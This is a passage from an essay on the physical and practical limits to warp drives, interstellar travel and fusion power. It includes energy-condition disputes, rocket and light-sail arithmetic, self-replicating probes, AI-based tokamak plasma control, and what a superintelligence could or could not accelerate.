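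A warp bubble would face difficulties besides energy. Barzegar and colleagues review an argument that the crew couldn't steer, because at speeds above c no signal from the ship can reach the front of the bubble. Somebody travelling slower than light would have to prepare the route in advance. Stefano Finazzi and colleagues calculated in 2009 that quantum radiation would build up exponentially inside the front wall and probably destroy the bubble.

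Warp drives also bring back the problem of Anna and Ben. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) explains that a single warp bubble doesn't violate causality, but two make it fairly easy to create a closed timelike curve.

### The dispute over positive energy

In 2021, three papers, by Erik Lentz, by Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire, and by Shaun Fell and Lavinia Heisenberg, presented warp drive designs that seemed to reduce or remove the need for negative energy. Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021) replied in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* that these papers had checked the energy measured by only one class of observers, those who drift along with the geometry, whereas the weak energy condition applies to all observers.

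The difference matters because a moving observer also picks up a contribution from pressure. Someone who moves at speed v along a direction in which the pressure is p measures an energy density of

γ²(ρ + pv²/c²)

where ρ is the density measured at rest. If ρ is 1 and p is −2 in the same units, an observer at rest finds nothing wrong, but one moving at 80 percent of the speed of light measures about −0.8. Santiago and colleagues proved that every physically reasonable drive of the usual kind, with flat space at each moment and clocks that all run at the same rate, has negative energy for somebody.

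Later work supports them. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) reached the same conclusion about Lentz's design. Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, tested four other drives using arithmetic that tracks its own rounding errors, and found violations in all of them. In one, the drifting observers missed about 73 percent of the places where the weak energy condition failed. However, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) repeats the positive-energy claims in a review of how astronomers might detect alien civilisations.

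It is harder to prove that faster-than-light travel needs negative energy in every possible geometry. Olum gave a general proof in *Superluminal travel requires negative energies*, defining a faster-than-light path as one that arrives before all its neighbours. But other physicists have since argued that his assumptions don't hold for Alcubierre's drive.

Barzegar and colleagues prove that nobody can accelerate a stationary warp bubble of the usual kind past the speed of light in a spacetime where the complete state of the world at one moment determines everything before and after. They also cite an earlier theorem by Robert Low that covers any sort of drive. It shows that if the matter involved is physically reasonable, no decision can get a ship to its destination sooner than light would allow.

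### A warp drive slower than light

*Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues, 2024) describes a warp drive that travels slower than light. The drive is a shell with an inner radius of 10 metres, an outer radius of 20 metres and a mass of 2.365 Jupiters. Inside, space drags passengers gently in one direction, so light takes 7.6 billionths of a second longer to cross the shell one way than the other. The team checked the energy conditions for a large sample of observers and found no violations.

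Such a shell would be more than 600,000 times as dense as an atomic nucleus, and no known material comes close. Barzegar and colleagues also argue that the shell isn't a valid solution, because the first step of its construction leads to a negative pressure where Fuchs and colleagues assumed a positive one. This objection may be too strong, because it relies on the assumption that clocks inside the shell run at the same rate as distant ones, whereas the shell's gravity should slow them. Fuchs and colleagues also treat the first step only as a rough guess that they correct later.

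The larger problem is that the shell only coasts at a constant velocity. Fuchs and colleagues call efficient acceleration one of the foremost problems in the field. *Radiative steering of warp shells* (Le, June 2026) showed mathematically that a similar shell could accelerate by giving off light. To reach half the speed of light and stop again, it would have to radiate away 26/27 of its mass. An ideal rocket that shone all its light straight backwards would lose only two thirds of its mass for the same changes in speed.

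### What more intelligence could settle

Many of the open questions here are mathematical. Physicists have had Einstein's equations since 1915, and they need no new experiments to work out which solutions exist, which are stable and which need negative energy. People aren't especially good at this work. Barzegar and colleagues list 37 errors in the warp-drive literature, most of them in peer-reviewed papers, and a system that checked proofs reliably could have caught them before publication. Such a system might also find a loophole that everyone has missed, or prove that none exists.

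Chronology protection is a harder problem, because it probably depends on quantum gravity. A superintelligence might think of the right theory, but the most direct test would need energies near the Planck energy, which no accelerator is likely to reach.

I expect that travel to the past is impossible. If so, a superintelligence could prove it sooner than physicists will, but it couldn't find a way around it. If travel to the past is possible, a superintelligence would still have to collect negative energy on the scale of a planet or a star, or find a solution that doesn't need any, and the laws of physics might not allow one.

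## Travel to the planets and the stars

A ship that stays slower than light needs no negative energy, but it does need a great deal of ordinary energy. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light years away. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, would take roughly 75,000 years to travel that far. At a tenth of the speed of light, almost 1,800 times Voyager's speed, the trip would take a little over 42 years.

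### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing mass backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at a speed v_e relative to itself. Total momentum can't change, so the rocket gains a small amount of speed dv, where

m dv = v_e dm

The rocket is now slightly lighter, so the next bit of propellant adds slightly more speed. Adding up all these gains, from the full mass m₀ to the mass m₁ that remains when the propellant runs out, gives the total change in speed:

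Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁)

The mass ratio m₀/m₁ is therefore e^(Δv/v_e). Each time Δv increases by one exhaust speed, the starting mass is multiplied by about 2.7, because the rocket must also carry the propellant it will burn later.

NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* describes a rocket headed to low orbit. Propellant makes up about 90 percent of the rocket's weight at launch, and structure and engines make up most of the rest, leaving about 1 percent for the payload.

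The best chemical fuel in common use, hydrogen burned with oxygen, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. Better engines could raise that only slightly. Burning a kilogram of the mixture releases about 13 million joules, and if all of that energy went into moving the exhaust, the exhaust speed would be about 5.2 kilometres a second.

This is fast enough for Mars. On a propellant-saving route, a ship must change its speed by about 3.6 kilometres a second to leave low Earth orbit, 2.1 to enter a low orbit around Mars and another 2.1 to leave for home, where the atmosphere can slow it down. The total of 7.8 gives a mass ratio of 5.7, so propellant would make up 82 percent of the ship's mass at departure. Landing on Mars or making a quicker trip would take more. SpacePolicyOnline's *Aggressive Nuclear Propulsion R&D Effort Needed To Send Humans to Mars* describes a NASA plan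 for a crew of four to make the round trip within 750 days, with 30 days on the surface.

To reach a tenth of the speed of light, a rocket burning the same fuel would need a mass ratio of about 10²⁹⁰⁰. The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a chemical rocket with the mass of the visible universe couldn't bring a single atom up to that speed.

### Nuclear engines

In a nuclear thermal rocket, a reactor heats hydrogen, which escapes through a nozzle. In a nuclear electric ship, the reactor generates electricity, which drives charged atoms out of a thruster. Myers (2024) lists requirements for a crewed Mars ship that correspond to exhaust speeds of about 8.8 kilometres a second for the thermal engine and at least 20 for the electric one.

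Nuclear reactions release enough energy to produce far faster exhaust than that. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what fission, fusion and antimatter rockets could achieve if nearly all of the energy released went into the exhaust. Nobody has built a rocket that does this.

| Engine | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio for the Mars trip | Mass ratio for a tenth of light speed |
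|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4.5 | 5.7 | 10²⁹⁰⁰ |
| Nuclear thermal | 8.8 | 2.4 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Nuclear electric | 20 | 1.5 | 10⁶⁶⁰ |
| Ideal fission | 12,000 | about 1 | 12 |
| Ideal fusion | 25,000 | about 1 | 3.3 |
| Antimatter | 170,000 | about 1 | 1.2 |

Faster exhaust saves propellant but takes more power for the same thrust. An engine with power P and exhaust speed v_e can produce a thrust of at most 2P/v_e, so a 48-kilowatt thruster with an exhaust speed of 20 kilometres a second pushes with less than 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. It has to run for months, and its slow spiral away from the Earth takes a larger Δv than the table allows for. According to Myers, a crewed electric ship needs 1 to 2 megawatts from a power system weighing no more than 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Even at that target, the power system would weigh 20 to 40 tonnes.

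Progress towards such engines has been slow. The United States put a small reactor into orbit in 1965, and it ran for 43 days. NASA has since spent more than $20 billion on at least 12 programmes for nuclear-powered spacecraft, according to Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026), and it blames "an execution problem" for the results. In June 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled DRACO, a nuclear thermal rocket that it was developing with NASA. Futurism's *NASA Announces Nuclear Mission to Mars by 2028* reports that DARPA had come to expect less from the engine and that cheaper launches had weakened the case for it. When propellant costs less to launch, an engine that needs less of it saves less money.

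NASA plans to launch a nuclear electric craft, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, in late 2028. The craft would take about a year to carry three small helicopters to Mars, which is no faster than chemical rockets. International Business Times' *NASA's SR-1 Freedom Nuclear Spacecraft Set to Launch Ingenuity-Style Helicopters to Mars* gives the reactor's output as about 20 kilowatts. The craft will rely on solar power for much of the trip. In October 2026 NASA and its partners settled several parts of the design, but they are still deciding how much power the reactor should produce.

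None of this history suggests an upper limit on what greater intelligence can achieve. Better designs might have saved some of these programmes, but a superintelligence would still have needed enriched uranium, permission to launch it and continued government funding.

### What a fast ship costs in energy

Even a perfect engine has to supply the ship's energy of motion. At a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram has

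½v² = ½ × (3 × 10⁷)² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

which is about the energy of a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion. A rocket needs more than this, because its exhaust carries energy away too. Going twice as fast takes four times the energy and still leaves a trip of 21 years.

A kilogram in low orbit has only about 33 million joules more energy than it had on the ground, roughly a dollar's worth of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Harry Jones of NASA calculated in 2018 that the Space Shuttle had cost $54,500 for each kilogram it could lift, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 cost $2,720 at its advertised price. SpaceX has raised its prices somewhat since then. Nearly all of the remaining cost is for things other than energy, and engineers can reduce it with rockets that fly more often and need fewer repairs.

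At the same price for electricity, bringing a kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light would cost at least $12.5 million. Energy may become cheaper, but no design can reduce the minimum energy needed per kilogram. Designers can reduce the ship's mass by building lighter engines and smaller payloads and by making parts reliable enough that the ship needs fewer spares. A 30-gram probe would need as much energy as a large power station produces in four hours. A 1,000-tonne ship would need about as much as humanity uses in nine months.

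### Stopping, dust and delay

A rocket that must stop at its destination has to carry the propellant for braking while it speeds up, which squares the mass ratio. The ratio rises from 3.3 to about 11 for an ideal fusion rocket, and from 12 to more than 150 for an ideal fission rocket. A ship might avoid this by using a large magnetic loop to brake against the thin gas and magnetic fields around it, but nobody has tried this in space.

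Dust becomes dangerous at these speeds. A grain weighing a millionth of a gram would strike a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT. A better shield can reduce the damage but adds mass.

Distance also makes it impossible to steer an interstellar probe from Earth. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars but more than four years to reach Proxima, so a probe there would receive a reply eight and a half years after sending a message. A more intelligent machine on board wouldn't need instructions, but people on Earth would still learn of its decisions more than four years late.

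### Breakthrough Starshot

A light sail avoids the rocket equation by leaving both engine and fuel behind. Light of power P that bounces off a mirror pushes it with a force of 2P/c, which is tiny unless the light is extremely powerful. In 2016 Yuri Milner pledged $100 million towards Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to push sails weighing a few grams with a 100-gigawatt laser array on the ground. The force of that much light is about equal to the weight of an adult. The array would accelerate a sail to 20 percent of the speed of light in ten minutes, and the sail would reach Proxima's neighbourhood in a little over 20 years.

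Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that Starshot is on hold and that most of the $100 million never appeared. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose work inspired the plan, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, replies that the project paused in 2024 but was not cancelled, that its first phase cost about $25 million, and that it was only meant to look for fatal flaws. Benford led the project's work on sails, so he isn't neutral, but both accounts agree that researchers found no fatal flaw. He concedes that most of the solutions are still only concepts that need experiments.

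In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), Benford writes that Starshot's laser array would have to exceed present ones about 100,000-fold in size and power. One engineer told Scientific American that lasers now cost about $100 per watt and would have to fall to between 1 and 5 cents. That would reduce the cost of 100 gigawatts of lasers from about $10 trillion to between $1 billion and $5 billion. The same engineer thought a launch might be 30 or 40 years away.

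The sail couldn't stop, either. It would cross a region as wide as the Earth's orbit in less than an hour and a half, then spend years or decades sending home about 100 kilobytes of data, less than the size of many single photographs. Slower probes would be better at sending data. According to Benford, in the cheapest designs a probe that travels half as fast can weigh 16 times as much, which leaves room for a stronger transmitter. Nearly all of these obstacles are frictions that cheaper lasers and better materials would ease, and a superintelligence might well find better materials.

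### Machines and human passengers

Each crew member consumes about 5 kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day. Without recycling, four people would need 15 tonnes of supplies for NASA's 750-day Mars trip and more than 300 tonnes to reach Proxima at a tenth of the speed of light. Time dilation at that speed would shorten the trip for the crew by only about 11 weeks. They would also need radiation shielding and a way to return, which most of them would presumably want.

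Machines need much less than people do to survive the journey. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) lists only an energy source and protection from radiation and small meteorites. A machine can also switch itself off for most of the journey, and its owners can send many copies, expecting to lose most of them.

A probe without a crew can also accelerate faster. Starshot's sails would have to withstand up to 40,000 times the acceleration of gravity, which would kill a person instantly, but they would finish accelerating while still close to the Earth. A crewed sail accelerating at 1 g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth, would take 35 days to reach a tenth of the speed of light. By then it would be 300 times as far from the laser as the Earth is from the Sun, and the beam would have to stay focused over that whole distance.

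A machine's greatest advantage is that it might be able to build more machines when it arrives. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that most of the resources would then be spent at the destination, and cites estimates that self-copying probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. People can reproduce too, but they need a habitable place to do it.

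### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg go further, arguing that self-copying probes could set out for every reachable galaxy using only known physics. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can. Since a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, they settle on a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and arms. Their upper bound on its mass is 500 tonnes, from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

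The energy would come from solar collectors made from material mined on Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, mine the surface and put new collectors into orbit around the Sun, which would send back power for more mining. Growth would therefore be exponential, and if each batch took five years to process, Mercury would be used up after 31 years. The finished swarm would capture the Sun's light and turn a third of it into useful power.

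Fixed launchers then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for stopping.

| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch energy, as time from the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

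With 500-tonne replicators the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still brief by the standards of a galaxy.

The energy budget is correct given its assumptions, but the engineering is much less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as their weakest points, and the results depend exponentially on both. They assume that the fission rocket uses 90 percent of the energy in its fuel. At 50 percent, which they think current reactor designs could exceed, the probe's mass at launch would rise from about 31 tonnes to 3,500. They also assume that the rocket consumes its own engine as propellant, leaving only the 30-gram replicator, but it's hard to see how a fusion engine could keep working as it shrank to almost nothing.

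For dust, the number of probes needed to get one through is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. With an area of one square centimetre, the antimatter probe needs R of about 31, which they round up to 40. Ten times the area, or ten times the dust, would raise R to more than 700 trillion. They use the same square centimetre for the 15-tonne fusion probe, which at the density of water would have to be a rod 150 kilometres long. A thicker probe could carry a shield, but they don't work one out.

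A gun that accelerated a probe to 80 percent of the speed of light would be slightly longer than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, even at 40,000 times the acceleration of gravity. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that lasers could replace the gun. The longest trips also take billions of years, and nobody has made a machine that still works after even a thousand.

Most of these difficulties shrink for probes that travel more slowly to nearby stars. If a launcher accelerated a fusion probe to a tenth of the speed of light, the probe would need a mass ratio of only 3.3 to stop. The paper's case that machines could spread through this galaxy is therefore fairly good, and much stronger than its case that they could reach the most distant galaxies within range.

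### The case against settling other stars

Some physicists have dismissed interstellar travel altogether. Around 1960 Edward Purcell calculated that even a perfect fusion rocket would need a mass ratio of more than a billion to reach 99 percent of the speed of light, and concluded that such ideas belonged on cereal boxes. His arithmetic was right, but it rules out only very fast rockets. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) takes the more moderate view that space is too large for any foreseeable journey much beyond the nearest stars, except perhaps by self-copying probes.

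That exception depends on machines that don't exist. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) suggests that a fully robotic self-copying factory might come only in the very distant future, and proposes one that people would help to run. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) calls the same technology a near-term prospect. Living cells show that self-copying is possible, but these machines would also have to make complex parts, such as computer chips, from asteroid material. Building them is mostly a design problem, so greater intelligence should help with it more than with almost anything else in spaceflight.

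Human settlers face a harder version of the problem, because they would have to take a working ecosystem with them. From 1991 to 1993, eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 percent of the air in 16 months, until the managers pumped in more. A superintelligence could probably have predicted that, but anyone who wanted to be sure that a sealed habitat would last 43 years might have to run one for that long.

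The energy alone for a 1,000-tonne ship would cost at least $12.5 trillion at today's prices, and the people who paid would probably die before the settlers could send back anything but messages. Benford cites the engineer Kevin Parkin, who is more hopeful. Parkin observes that energy production has doubled about every 40 years since 1800, and he thinks this growth would make the energy for the simplest crewed missions affordable by the end of this century. Cost is a friction, but it could still prevent settlement for ever if nobody ever wanted it enough to pay.

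Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, which is some evidence that travel between stars is harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think. If it were as easy as they think, older civilisations could have reached us by now, having had billions of years to do so. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that one explanation is a limit on technology far lower than they assume, though it would have to stop every species that ever tried. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested another explanation, that any species clever enough to build self-copying probes would see how dangerous they were and decide not to. Intelligent life may also be extremely rare, in which case its absence here is no evidence of how hard the journey is.

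## Fusion power

Nobody has built a fusion rocket or a fusion power station, though governments have been working on the power station since the 1950s. Physical law allows fusion, which powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb, but it is hard to release the energy steadily in a machine that lasts and pays for itself.

### Temperature, density and time

Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries away four fifths of the energy.

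Atomic nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so only very fast ones get close enough to fuse. The fuel therefore has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. It also has to be dense enough for nuclei to meet often, and hold its heat long enough for fusion to replace the heat it loses.

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how these requirements fit together. Suppose each cubic metre of plasma contains n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, at a temperature T measured in units of energy. The neutrons escape, but magnets can hold the charged helium nuclei, which heat each cubic metre with a power of

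¼n²⟨σv⟩E

Here ⟨σv⟩ describes how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma contains 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ, where τ is the energy confinement time. (This is how long heat stays in the plasma, not how long the machine runs.) The plasma keeps itself hot if the heating at least equals the loss, which means that

nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩E)

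The left-hand side is called the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, also count the energy the plasma loses as X-rays. They find that the requirement is lowest at 14 thousand electronvolts (keV), or about 160 million degrees Celsius, where the triple product must reach 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Releasing as much fusion energy as the fuel absorbs requires a triple product only about a sixth as large.

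High density can make up for a short confinement time, but neither density nor time can make up for a low temperature. A tokamak, which holds plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, might contain 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, several hundred thousand times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air. It would need to keep its heat for about two seconds. A fuel pellet crushed by a laser holds together for only about a tenth of a billionth of a second, so it has to be more than ten billion times denser than the tokamak's plasma.

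### More energy than the fuel receives

In newspaper reports, "net energy" from fusion usually means that the reactions released more energy than the heating delivered to the fuel. The ratio of the two is the gain, Q. Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser in California, has achieved a gain above 1.

| Machine | Year | Fusion energy released | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET (tokamak, UK) | 2023 | 69 megajoules | 0.37 |
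| NIF | 2022 | 3.15 megajoules | 1.5 |
| NIF | 2024 | 5.2 megajoules | 2.4 |
| NIF | 2025 | 8.6 megajoules | 4.13 |

NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target in December 2022 and only slightly more, 2.08 megajoules, for the 2025 record. An earlier attempt with the same target design as the record shot produced about 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, credits the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. The record still stood in March 2026, but *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that growing damage to the optics had forced NIF to limit its laser energy temporarily. In April the US government approved a project to make the laser more powerful.

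JET reached its highest gain, 0.64, in 1997. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that its last campaigns were meant to practise long pulses for a larger machine rather than to break the record for gain.

### More electricity than the plant uses

NIF draws about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even its best shot returned less than 3 percent of that, and only as heat. A plant produces as much electricity as it uses when

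ab(Q + 1) = 1

where a is the share of the input electricity that reaches the fuel or target as heating, and b is the share of the resulting heat that the plant turns back into electricity. For an ordinary steam turbine, b is about 0.4. If a is 0.7, which is typical of magnetic fusion, the plant breaks even at a gain of about 2.6. NIF's lasers deliver only about 0.7 percent of the electricity they draw, so a plant built around them would need a gain of about 360. Lasers that delivered 10 percent would reduce this to 24.

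A plant also needs electricity left over to sell. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that this takes a gain of at least 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for laser fusion, far more than any machine has achieved.

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it won't generate electricity. In 2024 its managers postponed the main experiments with deuterium and tritium from 2035 to 2039.

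### Continuous operation and a competitive price

In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST sustained a plasma for just over 22 minutes, a few weeks after the Chinese tokamak EAST reached almost 18. These plasmas contained no tritium and produced hardly any fusion energy. JET produced a lot of fusion energy, but only for about five seconds. NIF had achieved a gain above 1 only eight times by May 2025, whereas a laser power station would have to do so several times a second. At ten shots a second, NIF's record yield would be 86 megawatts of heat, which is less than a small coal plant produces.

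No fusion plant has sold electricity, so there is no price to compare with that of other power stations.

### SPARC and other private machines

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company, hopes its tokamak SPARC will be the second machine to exceed a gain of 1. At a fixed temperature, fusion power per cubic metre grows with the square of the plasma's pressure, and the pressure a tokamak can hold grows with the square of its magnetic field. Doubling the field therefore allows 16 times the power. SPARC's field should be about 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, which allows nearly 30 times the power per cubic metre, so SPARC can be much smaller. Its magnets use superconductors of the family that Bednorz and Müller discovered in 1986, so part of the solution came from outside fusion research.

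Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that SPARC was about 80 percent complete in July 2026 and that investors had put $4 billion into the company. In May, the company planned to start operating SPARC in 2027, but in July its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, gave no new completion date.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build a power station, ARC, that would turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of electricity for the grid in the early 2030s. The company cites five peer-reviewed papers in support of the design (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The papers rely on simulations and results from other tokamaks, and they identify questions that only data from SPARC can answer.

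Most other companies are much further from a gain of 1. Tokamak Energy, in Britain, heated a plasma to about 110 million degrees, but the plasma's triple product was about 70 times too low. General Fusion, in Canada, used explosives to crush a chamber around a plasma. The density rose about 190-fold, which would have made the plasma more than 30 times hotter if no heat had escaped. Wurzel and Hsu report that the temperature of the nuclei rose by only 5 percent, because heat leaked out faster than the explosives could compress the plasma.

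### Plasma control

A tokamak's plasma can become unstable within thousandths of a second. In the worst case, called a disruption, the plasma dumps its heat onto the walls and can damage them. Preventing this depends mostly on good predictions and fast decisions, so AI has helped more here than with any other part of fusion.

In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Engineers normally design a separate controller for each property of the plasma, such as its position or current. The network instead learned by trial and error in a simulator, which rewarded it for holding the plasma in the right shape. It then ran the real machine without further training, adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

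In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues used neural networks to avoid tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin. This lets heat escape and can lead to a disruption. The team trained one network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to estimate how likely the plasma was to tear. A second network learned to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the risk of tearing low. In tests on DIII-D, the system avoided tearing, whereas a similar plasma under conventional control tore and was lost. The first network could forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which is long enough to act.

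Others have since extended this work. Controllers normally calculate the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements before correcting it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that skips this calculation and uses the measurements directly. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 demonstration of this approach on DIII-D and similar research on tokamaks in China and South Korea. Some of the newest controllers, including one for the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U, have run only in simulations.

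None of these systems has produced a record gain, and they may not work as well in a power station. The helium nuclei supply a share of the plasma's heating equal to

Q / (Q + 5)

Fusion reactions supplied about 11 percent of the plasma's heating in JET's best experiment, but they would supply 67 percent in ITER. A plasma that mostly heats itself may behave differently from any that these networks have learned from. CFS is building a detailed simulation of SPARC with NVIDIA and Siemens, and Mumgaard expects it to replace years of experiments with weeks of computing. That may be true once SPARC has supplied data to check the simulation against.

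Better design can also avoid disruptions. A stellarator holds its plasma with twisted magnets and doesn't need the large current that makes tokamaks prone to them. The magnets are so oddly shaped that physicists needed supercomputers to design those of Wendelstein 7-X, a large stellarator in Germany.

### Why testing materials takes years

The neutrons from fusion pass through the magnetic field and hit the wall. At a power of one megawatt per square metre, more than 4 × 10¹⁷ neutrons pass through each square metre every second. In a year at that power, they would knock each atom in a steel wall out of place about ten times on average. The neutrons also create helium inside the steel, which collects in bubbles and makes the steel brittle.

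Engineers can test steel in fission reactors, but fission neutrons have less energy than fusion neutrons and usually make far less helium for the same number of displaced atoms. Spain and its partners are therefore building IFMIF-DONES, a neutron source near Granada that will fire deuterium nuclei at liquid lithium. If it displaces each atom 20 times a year, a sample that has to withstand 50 displacements per atom will need two and a half years of irradiation, and an improved alloy would then need another two and a half years.

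A stronger beam would shorten the test but might leave the steel in a different state. Many displaced atoms drift back into gaps in the metal, and they have less time to do so when the damage comes faster. Beams of charged atoms can do the same amount of damage in days, but only in a layer around a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is too thin to show how a real wall would crack.

Greater intelligence could still help a lot. It could choose better alloys, test many of them at once and learn more from the fast experiments. It could also find a design that works with less durable steel. In 2015 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology team that first proposed ARC suggested a vacuum vessel that operators could lift out and replace. This would let a plant open before anyone had a steel that lasts for decades, though each replacement would take time and money.

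### Tritium

Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years and is very rare in nature. A plant the size of ARC would use about 60 kilograms in a year of continuous running, roughly twice the world's civilian supply. Most of that supply comes from Canadian fission reactors.

Fusion plants will have to make their own tritium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lithium splits into helium and tritium. But each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons will miss the lithium. Designers plan to make up the loss with beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one hits them. If a plant the size of ARC made 5 percent more tritium than it burned, it would have only about 3 kilograms a year left over to cover leaks and decay and to start other plants.

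Nobody has run this whole cycle in a fusion machine. Computers can already calculate fairly well where the neutrons will go. It's harder to predict how quickly operators could extract the tritium and how much would soak into the walls and pipes. Better simulations would reduce the uncertainty, but engineers need a strong source of fusion neutrons to test a complete system.

### Capital cost

The fuel for a fusion plant would cost little, but the plant would be expensive. Suppose a plant like ARC costs $4 billion and its owners pay 8 percent of that, or $320 million, a year in interest and repayments. If it delivers 400 megawatts for 80 percent of the year, those payments alone add $114 to the price of each megawatt-hour, more than twice the usual wholesale price in the United States. If wall repairs limit it to running for 40 percent of the year, the payments add $228. Stronger steel that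 reduced these repairs would therefore make the electricity cheaper, even if the plant cost just as much to build.

A shortage of money has also slowed the research. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency estimated that a crash programme could produce a demonstration plant by about 1990, but that funding at roughly the 1976 level never would. Budgets later fell below that level. The 1990 date was probably too optimistic, because in the early 1980s physicists found that heating a tokamak harder also made it lose heat faster. With more money, they might only have found this problem sooner.

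### Danger and licensing

A fission reactor contains enough fuel to run for months, and it can overheat even after it shuts down because its waste keeps giving off heat. Fusion stops by itself when the plasma cools or the magnets fail. The fusion machines that companies now plan contain no material that could sustain a chain reaction and shouldn't need emergency cooling, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). In a credible accident, the commission expects someone outside the site to receive less than 10 millisieverts of radiation, about the dose from one or two CT scans.

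The main hazards are the radioactive walls and the tritium, which can seep through metal and become part of water. ITER expects to hold up to 4 kilograms of tritium. Companies have told the commission to expect 5 to 10 million curies at their plants, or roughly 0.5 to 1 kilogram. NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power* gives less than 100 grams, so estimates of the amount still vary about tenfold.

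In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover industrial gauges and machines that sterilise medical equipment. This keeps fusion machines out of the legal category that includes fission power plants, according to Nuclear News' *NRC opens comment period for fusion regulatory changes* (2026). The commission published a proposed rule in February 2026 and accepted comments until 27 May. It has until the end of 2027 to finish the rule and had not announced a final version by late November 2026.

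Companies don't have to wait for a final federal rule. Forty states license most radioactive materials themselves, and National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* reports that Massachusetts and Washington have already approved work on fusion machines under their existing rules. Tennessee adopted its own fusion rule in June 2026. SPARC is already being built in Massachusetts.

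Safety concerns have caused some delay elsewhere. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding its vacuum vessel until the project provided more information, partly about radiation shielding. But later that year ITER's managers announced that important components were defective and needed repairs, which would have delayed the project anyway. So far, caution about radiation seems to explain only a small part of the delay in fusion. It could matter more once companies want to build hundreds of plants near cities.

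### Fusion as a friction

The main obstacles to fusion power are the cost of building the plants and a lack of evidence about materials and tritium. Better magnets, targets and software have already reduced some obstacles, and nothing known in physics prevents further progress. A superintelligence could probably save much of the time spent on designs that don't work. It would save less of the time spent irradiating steel and building large machines, unless it found a design that needed less of both.

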